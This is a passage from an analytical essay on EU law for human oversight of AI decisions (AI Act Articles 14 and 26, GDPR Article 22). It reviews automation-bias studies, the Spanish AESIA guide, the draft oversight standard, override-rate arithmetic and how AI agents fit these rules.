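Often nobody knows what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example about hiring from Langer and colleagues. A provider states that its software selects candidates from every group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software picks four men and three women. The women's rate of 30% is only 75% of the men's rate of 40%, which is below the provider's stated minimum. An overseer who lets this through may have trusted the software blindly,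 or may have reasoned that the difference shows nothing because one more woman would have made the rates equal. The outcome is the same in both cases. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the only workable evidence for now is expert testimony about the conditions of the review, based on records such as the time stamps of decisions.

Arguably, an authority does not have to reconstruct anyone's state of mind, because Article 14 is a design requirement. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which the Act defines as a process of "demonstrating" whether the system meets the requirements. A provider that never examined how people use its interface has little evidence that the system meets Article 14.

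Such an examination can also avoid the problem of not knowing the right answer, because whoever runs the test can plant the errors. Suppose the software company gives loan officers 100 applications, ten of which the software wrongly recommends refusing. A comparable group sees the same applications without any recommendation. If the group working alone spots eight of the ten mistaken refusals and the group with the software spots three, the company has measured how far its recommendations mislead people without having to ask anyone how aware they felt.

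This reply works better for providers than for deployers, because people in a trial know they are being watched and may behave quite differently during ordinary work at a bank. There is also no established procedure to copy. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) gives effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle. Extreme cases among deployers are still easy to prove. An employee who confirmed a refusal four seconds after opening a forty-page file relied on the software automatically, whether or not the refusal was correct. Automatic reliance is harder to prove when the employee spent a plausible amount of time on the file before agreeing.

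### The Spanish guide

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), gives more specific advice in its guide to Article 14. The guide came out of a Spanish pilot project in which companies tried out the Act's requirements. It is not binding, and the agency planned to update it after the Digital Omnibus. The version of 10 December 2025 includes two measures against automation bias.

One is training, followed by an evaluation of whether people have absorbed it. The other is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether its future users notice. In the guide's medical example, a system that doses insulin proposes an unsuitable amount based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to spot the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. In another example, the system proposes an amount of family aid that does not match the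 family's income and needs.

The provider supplies this mode, and the deployer uses it before the system goes live and as a training exercise. AESIA wants it available only in test environments, because a planted error could take effect in real operation. That caution makes sense for insulin, but it means the exercise measures reviewers only while they are practising. A reviewer who catches every planted error may still have stopped reading the real cases some months later. A bank could repeat the exercise regularly, which the guide permits. The guide does not allow it to plant errors in the live queue, though this could work if the software reliably intercepted them before any letter went out.

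AESIA also distinguishes between a human "in the loop", who validates each action before it takes effect, and a human "on the loop", who can reverse actions afterwards. For high-risk systems it usually recommends validating every action, however many there are. AESIA acknowledges elsewhere in the guide that the volume often makes this impossible, but it sets no limit on how many cases one person should validate. Without such a limit, reviewers who follow this advice could end up confirming everything. AESIA's more useful advice is to record both the action the system proposed and the action the responsible person finally took, which lets anyone with access to the records calculate the override rate.

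### The draft European standard

The measures that matter most in practice will probably come from a harmonised standard. Such standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and companies can use them to demonstrate compliance. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

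Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are jointly writing the standards for the AI Act. In February 2026, a single draft, prEN 18229-1, covered logging, transparency and human oversight, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). By May, that draft covered only logging, as the title page of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows. Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body released this draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

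The table of contents published by DIN goes further than the wording of Article 14(4)(b). It lists a clause on awareness of automation bias and a separate clause on testing for it. If the final standard makes such a test compulsory, a warning in the manual would not be enough for a provider that follows the standard. The two clauses together take up less than a page, however, while the requirements for biometric identification take up about two pages and include mechanisms to keep the reviewers independent of each other.

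Other headings cover overloaded overseers, the time available to react, and situations in which nobody could technically intervene in real time. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. AESIA usually recommends that a person approve each result before it takes effect, but none of these names describes that arrangement.

The standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to the scope in BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*. It will therefore do more to improve the design of the bank's software than to shorten the employee's queue, although one part covers how providers should specify the measures they leave to deployers.

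The oversight standard's content and timing could still change. ETUC reports that an earlier draft standard for the Act, on quality management, failed to win enough support from national members and drew 1,288 comments. CEN and CENELEC have also adopted a fast-track procedure for AI standards, which lets them skip the formal vote after a positive consultation result and leave the comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If they use this procedure for the oversight standard, a commenter who finds the bias test too vague may have to wait until the second edition for a change.

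According to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026), the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only whether a system is high-risk, and guidance on what providers and deployers of high-risk systems must do is to follow. Laux and Ruschemeier would like the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the required measures change as the evidence does. They regard testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will want to impose the cost on everyone.

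### The overseer who approves everything

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum override rate or a minimum time per case. Both place their duties on companies and public bodies, and neither requires the individual overseer to disagree with the system or even to read the case. Outside biometric identification, Article 14 does not require a human to check each result. A bank employee could therefore confirm every refusal for a year, and that alone would not put anyone in breach.

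Whether there is a breach depends on the reason for the agreement:

- If the employee reads the files and the software is right, nobody has done anything wrong.
- If the employee has 240 files a day and no training, the bank has not provided the competence and support that Article 26(2) requires.
- If the screen shows only a score, or makes reversing a refusal far more laborious than confirming it, the provider may have failed under Article 14.
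- If the employee has the time, training and tools but clicks anyway, the provider may have complied fully. The bank has breached Article 26(1) if the instructions require a real assessment of each file. Without such an instruction, its position is less clear, but a bank that knows what is happening and leaves the same person in the role can hardly maintain that it has assigned a competent overseer.

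Even a proven breach of these duties does not make the refusals solely automated decisions, because that depends on Article 22 of the GDPR. The EU's data protection authorities suggested in a joint opinion on the draft Act that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier respond that a decision can still be automated even when the provider and deployer comply fully with the AI Act and the overseer knows about automation bias. They rely on a broad reading of the SCHUFA ruling that the Court has not confirmed. However, the Working Party's older test gives the same result when an employee knows about the bias but confirms the refusals without reading them.

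## Whether human reviewers catch a machine's errors

Both laws assume that a competent person who examines a machine's proposal has a fair chance of noticing when it is wrong. If that assumption is wrong, a bank employee could read every file, pass the Working Party's test and still confirm most of the software's mistaken refusals. TechDispatch (2025), a series from the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists the belief that humans and machines work better together as one of several doubtful assumptions about oversight.

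### How researchers measure automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, for which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses the standard definitions. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when an employee confirms a mistaken refusal. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag, as when an employee overlooks a forged payslip because the software gave no warning.

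People also make mistakes without a machine, so one way to measure the bias is to have the same people judge the same cases with and without advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. It counted only the cases in which an expert had been right alone and then gave way to a wrong AI estimate. This happened at a rate of about 7%, within the 6–11% that earlier medical studies had found.

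The experts performed better overall with the AI than without it. But the 7% rate leaves out every case in which the expert would have been wrong anyway, so it does not mean that experts caught 93% of the AI's errors.

For oversight, the more useful measure is the share of the machine's errors that reviewers catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) calculate its complement, undercorrection (the share of wrong suggestions that a reviewer accepts), and overcorrection (the share of correct suggestions that a reviewer rejects). Both are necessary because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error without distinguishing wrong suggestions from correct ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a signal detection task for much the same reason, because the overseer has to distinguish real signs of trouble from the other information on the screen.

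### What reviewers miss

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, where autopilots and warning systems had taken over much of the crew's monitoring. *Black Box Warning* quotes the conclusion of Skitka and colleagues that automated cues made people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information". Pilots were therefore prone both to trust a wrong instrument and to check other information less because they had the instrument.

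Later experiments with medical software measured both kinds of error. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect alerts increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to warn about a dangerous prescription, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no alerts.

Wrong suggestions from a machine can greatly reduce a reviewer's accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

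People who check the work of language models have similar trouble. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six tasks each to do with an AI coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%, although the instructions had warned them that passing these checks did not guarantee correct code.

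In 34 of the 43 cases where programmers missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. A bank employee's sincere statement that a refusal looked right is therefore weak evidence that it was. Time was more informative. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not, although some of the difference must be the time it took to fix the code. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks without typing, probably because they were reading or thinking, so a bank that measured diligence by counting clicks could easily mistake careful review for carelessness.

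People also catch some kinds of error more often than others. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules on which figures counted. This is discouraging for the law because people usually want a human reviewer to apply judgment.

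### The European experiment with bankers and recruiters

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), from the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, is the study closest to the bank's situation. The researchers recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers and decided how much of a loan to pay back. Recruiters' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done the sums, and bankers' pay depended on how much of the loan one of theirs had paid back.

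About a third of the professionals decided without AI recommendations. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. Gaudeul and colleagues told the professionals in both AI groups which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

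The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, so the warning made no measurable difference. Those who decided alone favoured women, but those who used the generic AI discriminated against both women and Italians.

Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so they were not rubber-stamping its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals often departed from the advice, partly to suit their own preferences, but they still followed it enough to carry the AI's discrimination into their choices.

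The experiment does not cleanly test whether people notice errors, because participants had a financial reason to accept the generic AI's discrimination. Most would have earned more by following either AI completely, and the generic AI was slightly more accurate. Real lenders may have the same incentive. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

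### What makes the problem worse

People are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several things at once and when their shift is about to end, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. One user told Dissanayake and colleagues in an interview, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

More accurate software can reduce the number of errors that reach applicants even if it makes reviewers less careful. Suppose a bank's old software gets 50 of 1,000 proposals wrong and the employee reviewing them catches half, so 25 errors remain. New software gets only ten of 1,000 wrong, but the employee has become less careful and catches two. The share of errors caught has fallen from half to a fifth, but the number of applicants affected has fallen from 25 to eight.

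Trust does not always build quickly. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong, and found no effect on how people handled the next seven. Three suggestions may be too few to show the effect of working with the same software for months.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In the pathology experiment, a time limit did not make experts defer to wrong AI estimates more often, but it made them rely more on the AI, which increased the size of the resulting mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier work that found more reliance under time pressure and other work that found less.

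People defer more to a machine when its result is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. They also defer more when disagreeing creates work. Beck and colleagues required half their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and those participants rejected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was no lower, though, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. A bank's form that asks for reasons only when an employee reverses a refusal could likewise lead employees to reverse fewer refusals and uphold more wrong ones.

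Automation bias also varies with accountability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An employee who assumes that the software company has tested the score, and that the appeals desk will correct any mistakes, has less reason to check the file carefully. In Beck and colleagues' study, people's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age or other demographic factors did. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions.

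It is unclear how closely these figures match ordinary office work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks. The machines' error rates in these studies are also high. For example, 30% of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong. A reviewer who sees an error once a week might be less alert than the radiologists were. However, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias in studies where experts did tasks resembling their real jobs than in studies of online workers with no stake in the result.

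### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks the evidence undermines policies that require human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 such policies and found that people cannot reliably do the job the policies give them, and that the policies therefore legitimise systems that governments should perhaps not be using at all.

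The second and more damaging flaw is that human review can let an agency avoid defending a faulty tool. An agency whose risk score is often wrong can answer every criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. If the reviewer then misses the errors, the agency and the software company can both blame the reviewer. People affected by the score may end up worse off than if nobody had promised them a human check.

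Green would shift the burden of proof to the institution. Before the public reviews the proposal, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, reports that Green said in 2025 that overseers are often "on a tight schedule".

The best evidence that human reviewers can catch a machine's errors comes from a child-welfare hotline. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined how call workers used a risk score when deciding which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had produced some incorrect scores. The workers did not know about it, but they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong.

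This was real work with real consequences, so it is stronger evidence than most experiments. The workers were also free to contradict the score, and they could still see the correct case history in their data system even when the software had miscalculated its inputs. A bank employee who sees only a number lacks the advantage of that history.

Green's claim about what people can do is too sweeping if it means that nobody can oversee an algorithm, since the hotline's call workers were less likely to follow wrong scores. But that doesn't show that they caught most of them, and a policy that requires a human reviewer without requiring the conditions that helped the call workers can still make a bad system look legitimate. The AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring effective oversight and a conformity assessment before sale. Article 22 of the GDPR has no comparable test. To stay outside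 Article 22, a controller must show that its reviewers really weigh each case, but not that they catch errors.

### What the remedies achieve

Training people to use AI does not seem to be enough to make them catch its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial run in Pakistan in 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received sound advice and scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the average drop in those cases was about 28 points.

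According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been even larger. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show that the course was useless.

Knowing the subject seems to help more than knowing about AI. Among the programmers, beginners in Python fixed 17% of hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no difference. If the same is true of lending, a bank would do better to have an experienced loan officer review the decisions than to train a novice in AI.

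Another approach is to show reviewers how certain the machine is, or why it reached its result. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) found that confidence scores and training both had inconsistent benefits. Explanations have often been disappointing too. *From model failure to system harm* describes a study of 457 clinicians whose diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when the AI advising them was systematically biased. Showing them image-based explanations of its output made no significant difference.

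Five experiments with 731 participants, summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026), found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made checking easier than doing the whole task. A bank employee can look at the payslip to check the software's explanation that an applicant's income is below the limit, but has no quick way to check an explanation that the applicant's spending resembles that of past defaulters.

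A clearer display can make people overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues designed a screen that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

Making people decide before they see the machine's advice has a better record. This is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", measures that interrupt automatic acceptance. *AI Watchdog* reports that, in one-off decisions, they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But three of them failed in an experiment with 373 participants on judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Users tend to find the most effective ones frustrating, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

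If a bank's employees had to decide before seeing the software's score, the bank would lose most of the time the software was supposed to save. But it would have a record of what each employee thought before seeing the score, which is the kind of evidence Uber could not produce in Amsterdam.

Planted errors, which the Spanish guide recommends for training, may make reviewers more attentive only briefly. Dissanayake and colleagues gave programmers some tasks in which the agent's code visibly failed. The programmers fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the very next task, but in only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the results suggest that an annual exercise would do little to keep reviewers attentive in the following months.

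The effect of feedback may last longer. After the first three tasks, the programmers saw which of their solutions had worked. They then fixed 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%, while their confidence hardly changed. Practice could explain some of the improvement.

None of these experiments added a second reviewer, so the figures for two reviewers here are estimates. If two people each catch 41.5% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch about 66%. In practice, people tend to miss the same errors. The share of hidden defects that people fixed ranged from 8% on the hardest programming task to 75% on the easiest. Suppose half of a bank's errors are as hard to catch as those in the hardest task and half are as easy as those in the easiest. One reviewer still catches 41.5% on average, but two catch only about 55%, because the second mostly catches the same easy errors.

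The machine's advice can push both reviewers towards the same mistake. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between people who have seen the same suggestion can make their work look better than it is. A second reviewer is therefore most useful when they see neither the first reviewer's answer nor the machine's.

### What an override rate can show

Banks and regulators can seldom run an experiment, but they can usually count how often reviewers override the software. This override rate sets an upper limit on how many errors the reviewers can have caught.

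Let *e* be the share of the machine's proposals that are wrong, *r* the share that the reviewer overrides, and *c* the share of the wrong proposals that the reviewer catches. Out of *N* proposals, *eN* are wrong, and the reviewer catches *ceN* of them. Each catch is an override, so there cannot be more catches than overrides:

*ceN* ≤ *rN*, and therefore *c* ≤ *r*/*e*.

Suppose the software proposes a decision in 1,000 files, 50 of the proposals are wrong, and the employee overrides five. The error rate *e* is then 5% and the override rate *r* is 0.5%. The employee has caught at most 10% of the errors and let at least 45 wrong proposals through.

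The employee caught 10% of the errors only if all five overrides were justified. If two of them replaced a correct proposal with a wrong one, the employee caught three errors out of 50, or 6%. More generally, if the reviewer wrongly overrides a share *f* of the correct proposals, then *r* = *ce* + *f*(1 − *e*), so many combinations of justified and wrong overrides can produce the same override rate.

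So a high override rate is not reassuring either. An employee who overrides 100 of the 1,000 files could have caught all 50 errors or none. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment departed from the AI's advice very often and still passed on its discrimination. Green warns that people's overrides often make decisions worse.

A low rate can be just as misleading, because the limit depends heavily on how often the software is wrong. In the table, the employee's overrides stay at five and only the number of errors changes.

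| Wrong proposals in 1,000 files | Largest possible share caught | Fewest errors that got through |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 45 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 5 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 |

If the machine made 50 errors and the employee overrode it five times, at least 45 errors went uncorrected and the review is failing. If it made five errors, the employee may have caught them all. If it made only one, at least four of the overrides were mistakes, and the employee may be intervening too much.

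When errors are very rare, even an override rate of zero proves little about whether reviewers are checking the files. If the software is wrong once in 1,000 files on average, and errors occur independently, a batch of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of containing no errors, in which case even a perfect reviewer would override nothing.

The bank therefore needs to know the software's error rate, *e*, but cannot learn it from its reviewers' decisions. If it assumed that the software was wrong only where an employee had overridden it, *e* would equal the override rate, *r*, and the reviewers would appear to have caught every error. The bank cannot rely on complaints either, because many applicants never learn that they have a reason to complain. The software company's accuracy figure may come from a different group of customers.

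An independent audit avoids these problems. The auditors would draw a random sample of files, including ones where the employee agreed with the software, and decide each again without seeing the score or the earlier decision. If they saw the score, they could make the same mistakes as the employee. The bank would also have to define a wrong refusal. Refused applicants have no loan to repay, so the auditors could not use repayment to judge the decision and would have to apply the bank's lending criteria to the information in the file.

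The sample also has to be large enough. If auditors find ten wrong proposals in 200 files, the true error rate is probably between about 3% and 9%. An employee who overrides 0.5% of proposals has then caught at most 6% to 18% of the errors, which is poor either way. If auditors find none in 200, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The employee might have caught every error or no more than a third of them, and only a much larger sample could narrow that range.

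Planted errors would measure *c* directly, without requiring *e*, but only for the kinds of error planted. Almost any reviewer would score well on a test made up of easily spotted errors, such as swapped digits.

The limit is most useful for an employee who confirms every refusal. If *r* is zero and an audit finds even one mistaken refusal among the files the employee handled, the employee did not catch it, and *c* is zero for that batch. This does not prove that the review was token. The programmers who missed hidden defects had often spent several minutes on the code and believed it was right, and a bank employee can also read a file in good faith and miss a mistake.

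## Which agent actions these rules reach

Article 22 of the GDPR protects the person whom a decision concerns, whoever clicks, and the AI Act's oversight duties depend on what a system is for. Neither law regulates approval prompts as such. The law therefore treats a bank employee who confirms a refusal very differently from a holidaymaker who lets an AI agent buy a ticket, even if they click identical buttons. One has to establish whether the law requires a review before asking whether a click was a real one.

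*Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) in February 2026, distinguishes four levels of autonomy that a controller can choose for an agent. The agent may propose while a human operates, the two may collaborate, the agent may operate and consult a human or ask for approval, or the human may only observe. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* explains that whether Article 22 applies depends on the effects of the decision and the degree of meaningful human intervention, so the choice of level does not settle the question.

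For any action an agent proposes, four questions show whether Article 22 is relevant:

1. Is the action a decision about an individual?
2. Does it have a legal or similarly significant effect on that person?
3. Who is the controller?
4. Does the GDPR's exemption for household activities apply to that controller?

The answers depend largely on whether the person who approves is a member of an organisation's staff, the person affected, or a private user.

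### Staff who approve decisions about other people

Suppose an employer's agent reads 1,000 job applications, ranks them and drafts rejection emails, and a recruiter approves the emails before they go out. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes this as typical work for a recruitment agent and links it to Article 22. A rejection is a decision that significantly affects the applicant. The employer is the controller, and the AEPD treats an agent as a means the controller has chosen, so the employer remains responsible even when the agent acts autonomously. Hiring staff for a business also falls outside the GDPR's exemption for household activities. Article 22 therefore applies unless the recruiter's involvement was meaningful.

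With an agent, it can be hard to tell which step is the decision. Suppose the agent discards 900 applications on its own and asks the recruiter to approve interview invitations for the other 100. The recruiter may consider every invitation carefully, but nobody has approved the 900 exclusions. The SCHUFA ruling interprets "decision" broadly, so leaving someone off a shortlist could count as one even if the agent never sends a rejection. An employer therefore has to look for significant effects at every step, including those where the agent doesn't ask for approval.

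Many approvals by staff fall outside Article 22 because the decisions have little effect on people. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that finds events online and sends employees summaries matched to their declared interests. To count as significant, a decision must have the potential to significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, to have a prolonged or permanent impact, or in extreme cases to exclude or discriminate against people. A customer service agent's refusal of a €15 refund would rarely meet this test, but its closure of someone's only bank account probably would.

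An agent can also do harm without deciding anything, for example by emailing a customer's file to the wrong address. The AEPD places such actions outside Article 22 but expects controllers to manage the risk under the GDPR's general rules, particularly by making certain actions reversible. Article 22 does not require an approval prompt for these actions, though one may be a sensible precaution.

### When the person affected clicks

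The AEPD's guidance gives the example of an agent that detects a business trip in an employee's calendar, books transport and accommodation, and sends the employee a travel plan. If the agent asked the employee to approve the bookings first, the employee would be both the approver and the data subject. The GDPR would still apply, because the employer would remain the controller and a business trip is not a household activity. But Article 22 would not normally apply, because the choice between two trains seldom affects anyone significantly.

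If a decision significantly affects someone, that person's click cannot replace a review by the controller. For example, if a bank's AI agent proposes to halve a customer's overdraft limit and the customer taps "accept", nobody at the bank has considered the case, and the customer has no authority over the bank's lending decisions.

The customer's tap might still count as explicit consent, which is one of the exceptions in Article 22(2). To give valid consent, the customer must have known what they were agreeing to and been free to refuse. If the bank would have cut the limit anyway, the customer had no real choice. Valid consent would permit the decision, but the decision would still be automated.

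Consent is even more doubtful if the customer's own agent accepts the bank's proposal. The AEPD warns that an agent could give consent or enter into contracts in a user's name by mistake or because of an attack, and it does not want agents to give consent automatically without some kind of control. A bank that relied on the agent's acceptance would struggle to show that the customer had explicitly consented.

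### Private users and the household exemption

When a private user's own agent buys a flight, the purchase has a legal effect because it binds the user to a contract. Article 22 still does not fit well, because it gives people a right not to be "subject to" a decision, and here the user wanted the flight and delegated the choice, much as they might to a human travel agent. This is true even if the agent chooses badly, for example by booking a non-refundable flight at six in the morning, because a bad choice by someone's own assistant is a different problem from an organisation's decision about that person. The position would change if the company behind the agent used a profile of the user to decide something for its own purposes, such as whether to refuse them service.

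The user also benefits from the household exemption in Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR. The regulation does not apply to an individual who processes personal data for purely personal or household activities. According to the Data Protection Commission's *What is the household exemption?*, these activities include recreation and managing one's family affairs, but only if the individual does not make the data public or use them in a professional or commercial activity.

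The Court of Justice has interpreted the household exemption narrowly. It refused the exemption to a Swedish parish volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a website (*Lindqvist*, 2003), a homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street (*Ryneš*, 2014), and Jehovah's Witnesses who took notes about the people they visited (*Jehovan todistajat*, 2018). According to van de Sloot's *Home is where the heart is* (2023), the exemption is still ambiguous and uncertain, even after these cases and a partial revision in the GDPR.

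An agent that messages a friend to arrange dinner therefore normally stays within the exemption, whereas one that publishes a post naming a neighbour does not. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a parent's agent that rejects applicants for a nanny job. Rejection significantly affects the applicants, because the job is their livelihood, but for the parent, childcare is a family matter. If the exemption applies, the applicants cannot rely on Article 22 against the parent, although they could against a nursery.

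The exemption covers only the user. Under Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing, so a company that runs a consumer agent on its servers has GDPR duties of its own.

Outside the exemption, a private user can be a controller. In *A Matter of (Joint) control?*, van Mil and Quintais (2022) concluded that Google Assistant users are likely to be joint controllers with Google and outside developers, at least when the assistant collects other people's data and possibly when it transmits that data. They took this as evidence that the rules on controllers reach too far and are hard to apply.

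Agents make the problem bigger because they may have access to much more. Users of the open-source agent OpenClaw give it full access to their computer, including email and files, and it can act without asking each time, according to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a Trojan horse*. If such an agent ran entirely on its user's own computer and only for household purposes, perhaps nobody would have GDPR duties towards the friends whose emails it reads.

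### How a general-purpose agent becomes high-risk

The AI Act does not define agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission takes the view that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover agents, but calls its considerations "only preliminary". Nannini and colleagues agree that an agent meets every part of the definition of an AI system. That definition includes "varying levels of autonomy", so it covers both an agent that asks for approval before every action and one that never asks.

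Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, not its architecture. A coding agent and a recruitment agent may have the same design, but Annex III lists recruitment, under point 4(a), and not coding. It also lists evaluating individuals' creditworthiness, under point 5(b), but not buying flights or tidying files.

A general-purpose agent is harder to classify because its provider may advertise it for any office task. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, if a provider presents a system as widely applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A sentence excluding them in the terms of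 service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting CVs.

Under this approach, many general-purpose agents would be high-risk unless their providers clearly excluded high-risk uses. DLA Piper (2026) notes that many providers explicitly mention recruitment and public-sector decisions in their marketing, and suggests that the requirement for clear exclusions may be hard to meet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, welcome the draft as "much-needed clarity", because it had been unclear whether a provider could avoid the high-risk class just by describing its agent differently.

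One objection to the Commission's approach is that a provider can fail to mention a use without intending it. The same draft accepts that a system is not high-risk if the purpose defined by its provider includes no listed use. The approach is still reasonable for an agent sold for "any task", because the provider has chosen a description that includes recruitment. It is weaker for an agent with a modest description and unusually broad abilities. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice may disagree with them.

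Dividing the work among several agents does not avoid high-risk classification. The European Commission would assess the agents as a single system if together they materially influence decisions about individuals, for example when one reads CVs, another scores them and a third sends the rejections. A genuinely separate procedural function could still qualify for an exemption. A recruiter's final approval does not change the classification either, as Angene points out in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (2026).

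An organisation can also make an agent high-risk by changing its use. Suppose a company buys an agent that the provider has clearly limited to scheduling meetings, then sets it to rank job applicants. Under Article 25(1), the company has changed the intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with the design duties of Article 14. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, since the 2026 amendment, the original provider must give the new provider documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its agent for high-risk use. The company could therefore have all the duties of a provider without the information it needs to fulfil them.

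### Why a private user is not a deployer

The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so someone who uses an agent privately does not have the Article 26 duties to appoint a competent overseer, follow the provider's instructions and keep logs. A freelancer who uses the same agent to run a business is a deployer, but has these duties only if the agent is high-risk.

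The provider of a high-risk agent keeps its own duties, including the general design requirement in Article 14(1), even if its customers are private users. That requirement still makes sense for private users, but the list of five abilities in Article 14(4) fits them badly. Article 14(4) covers how the provider supplies the system "to the deployer" and what it enables the people "to whom human oversight is assigned" to do. A private user is not a deployer, and nobody has assigned them oversight.

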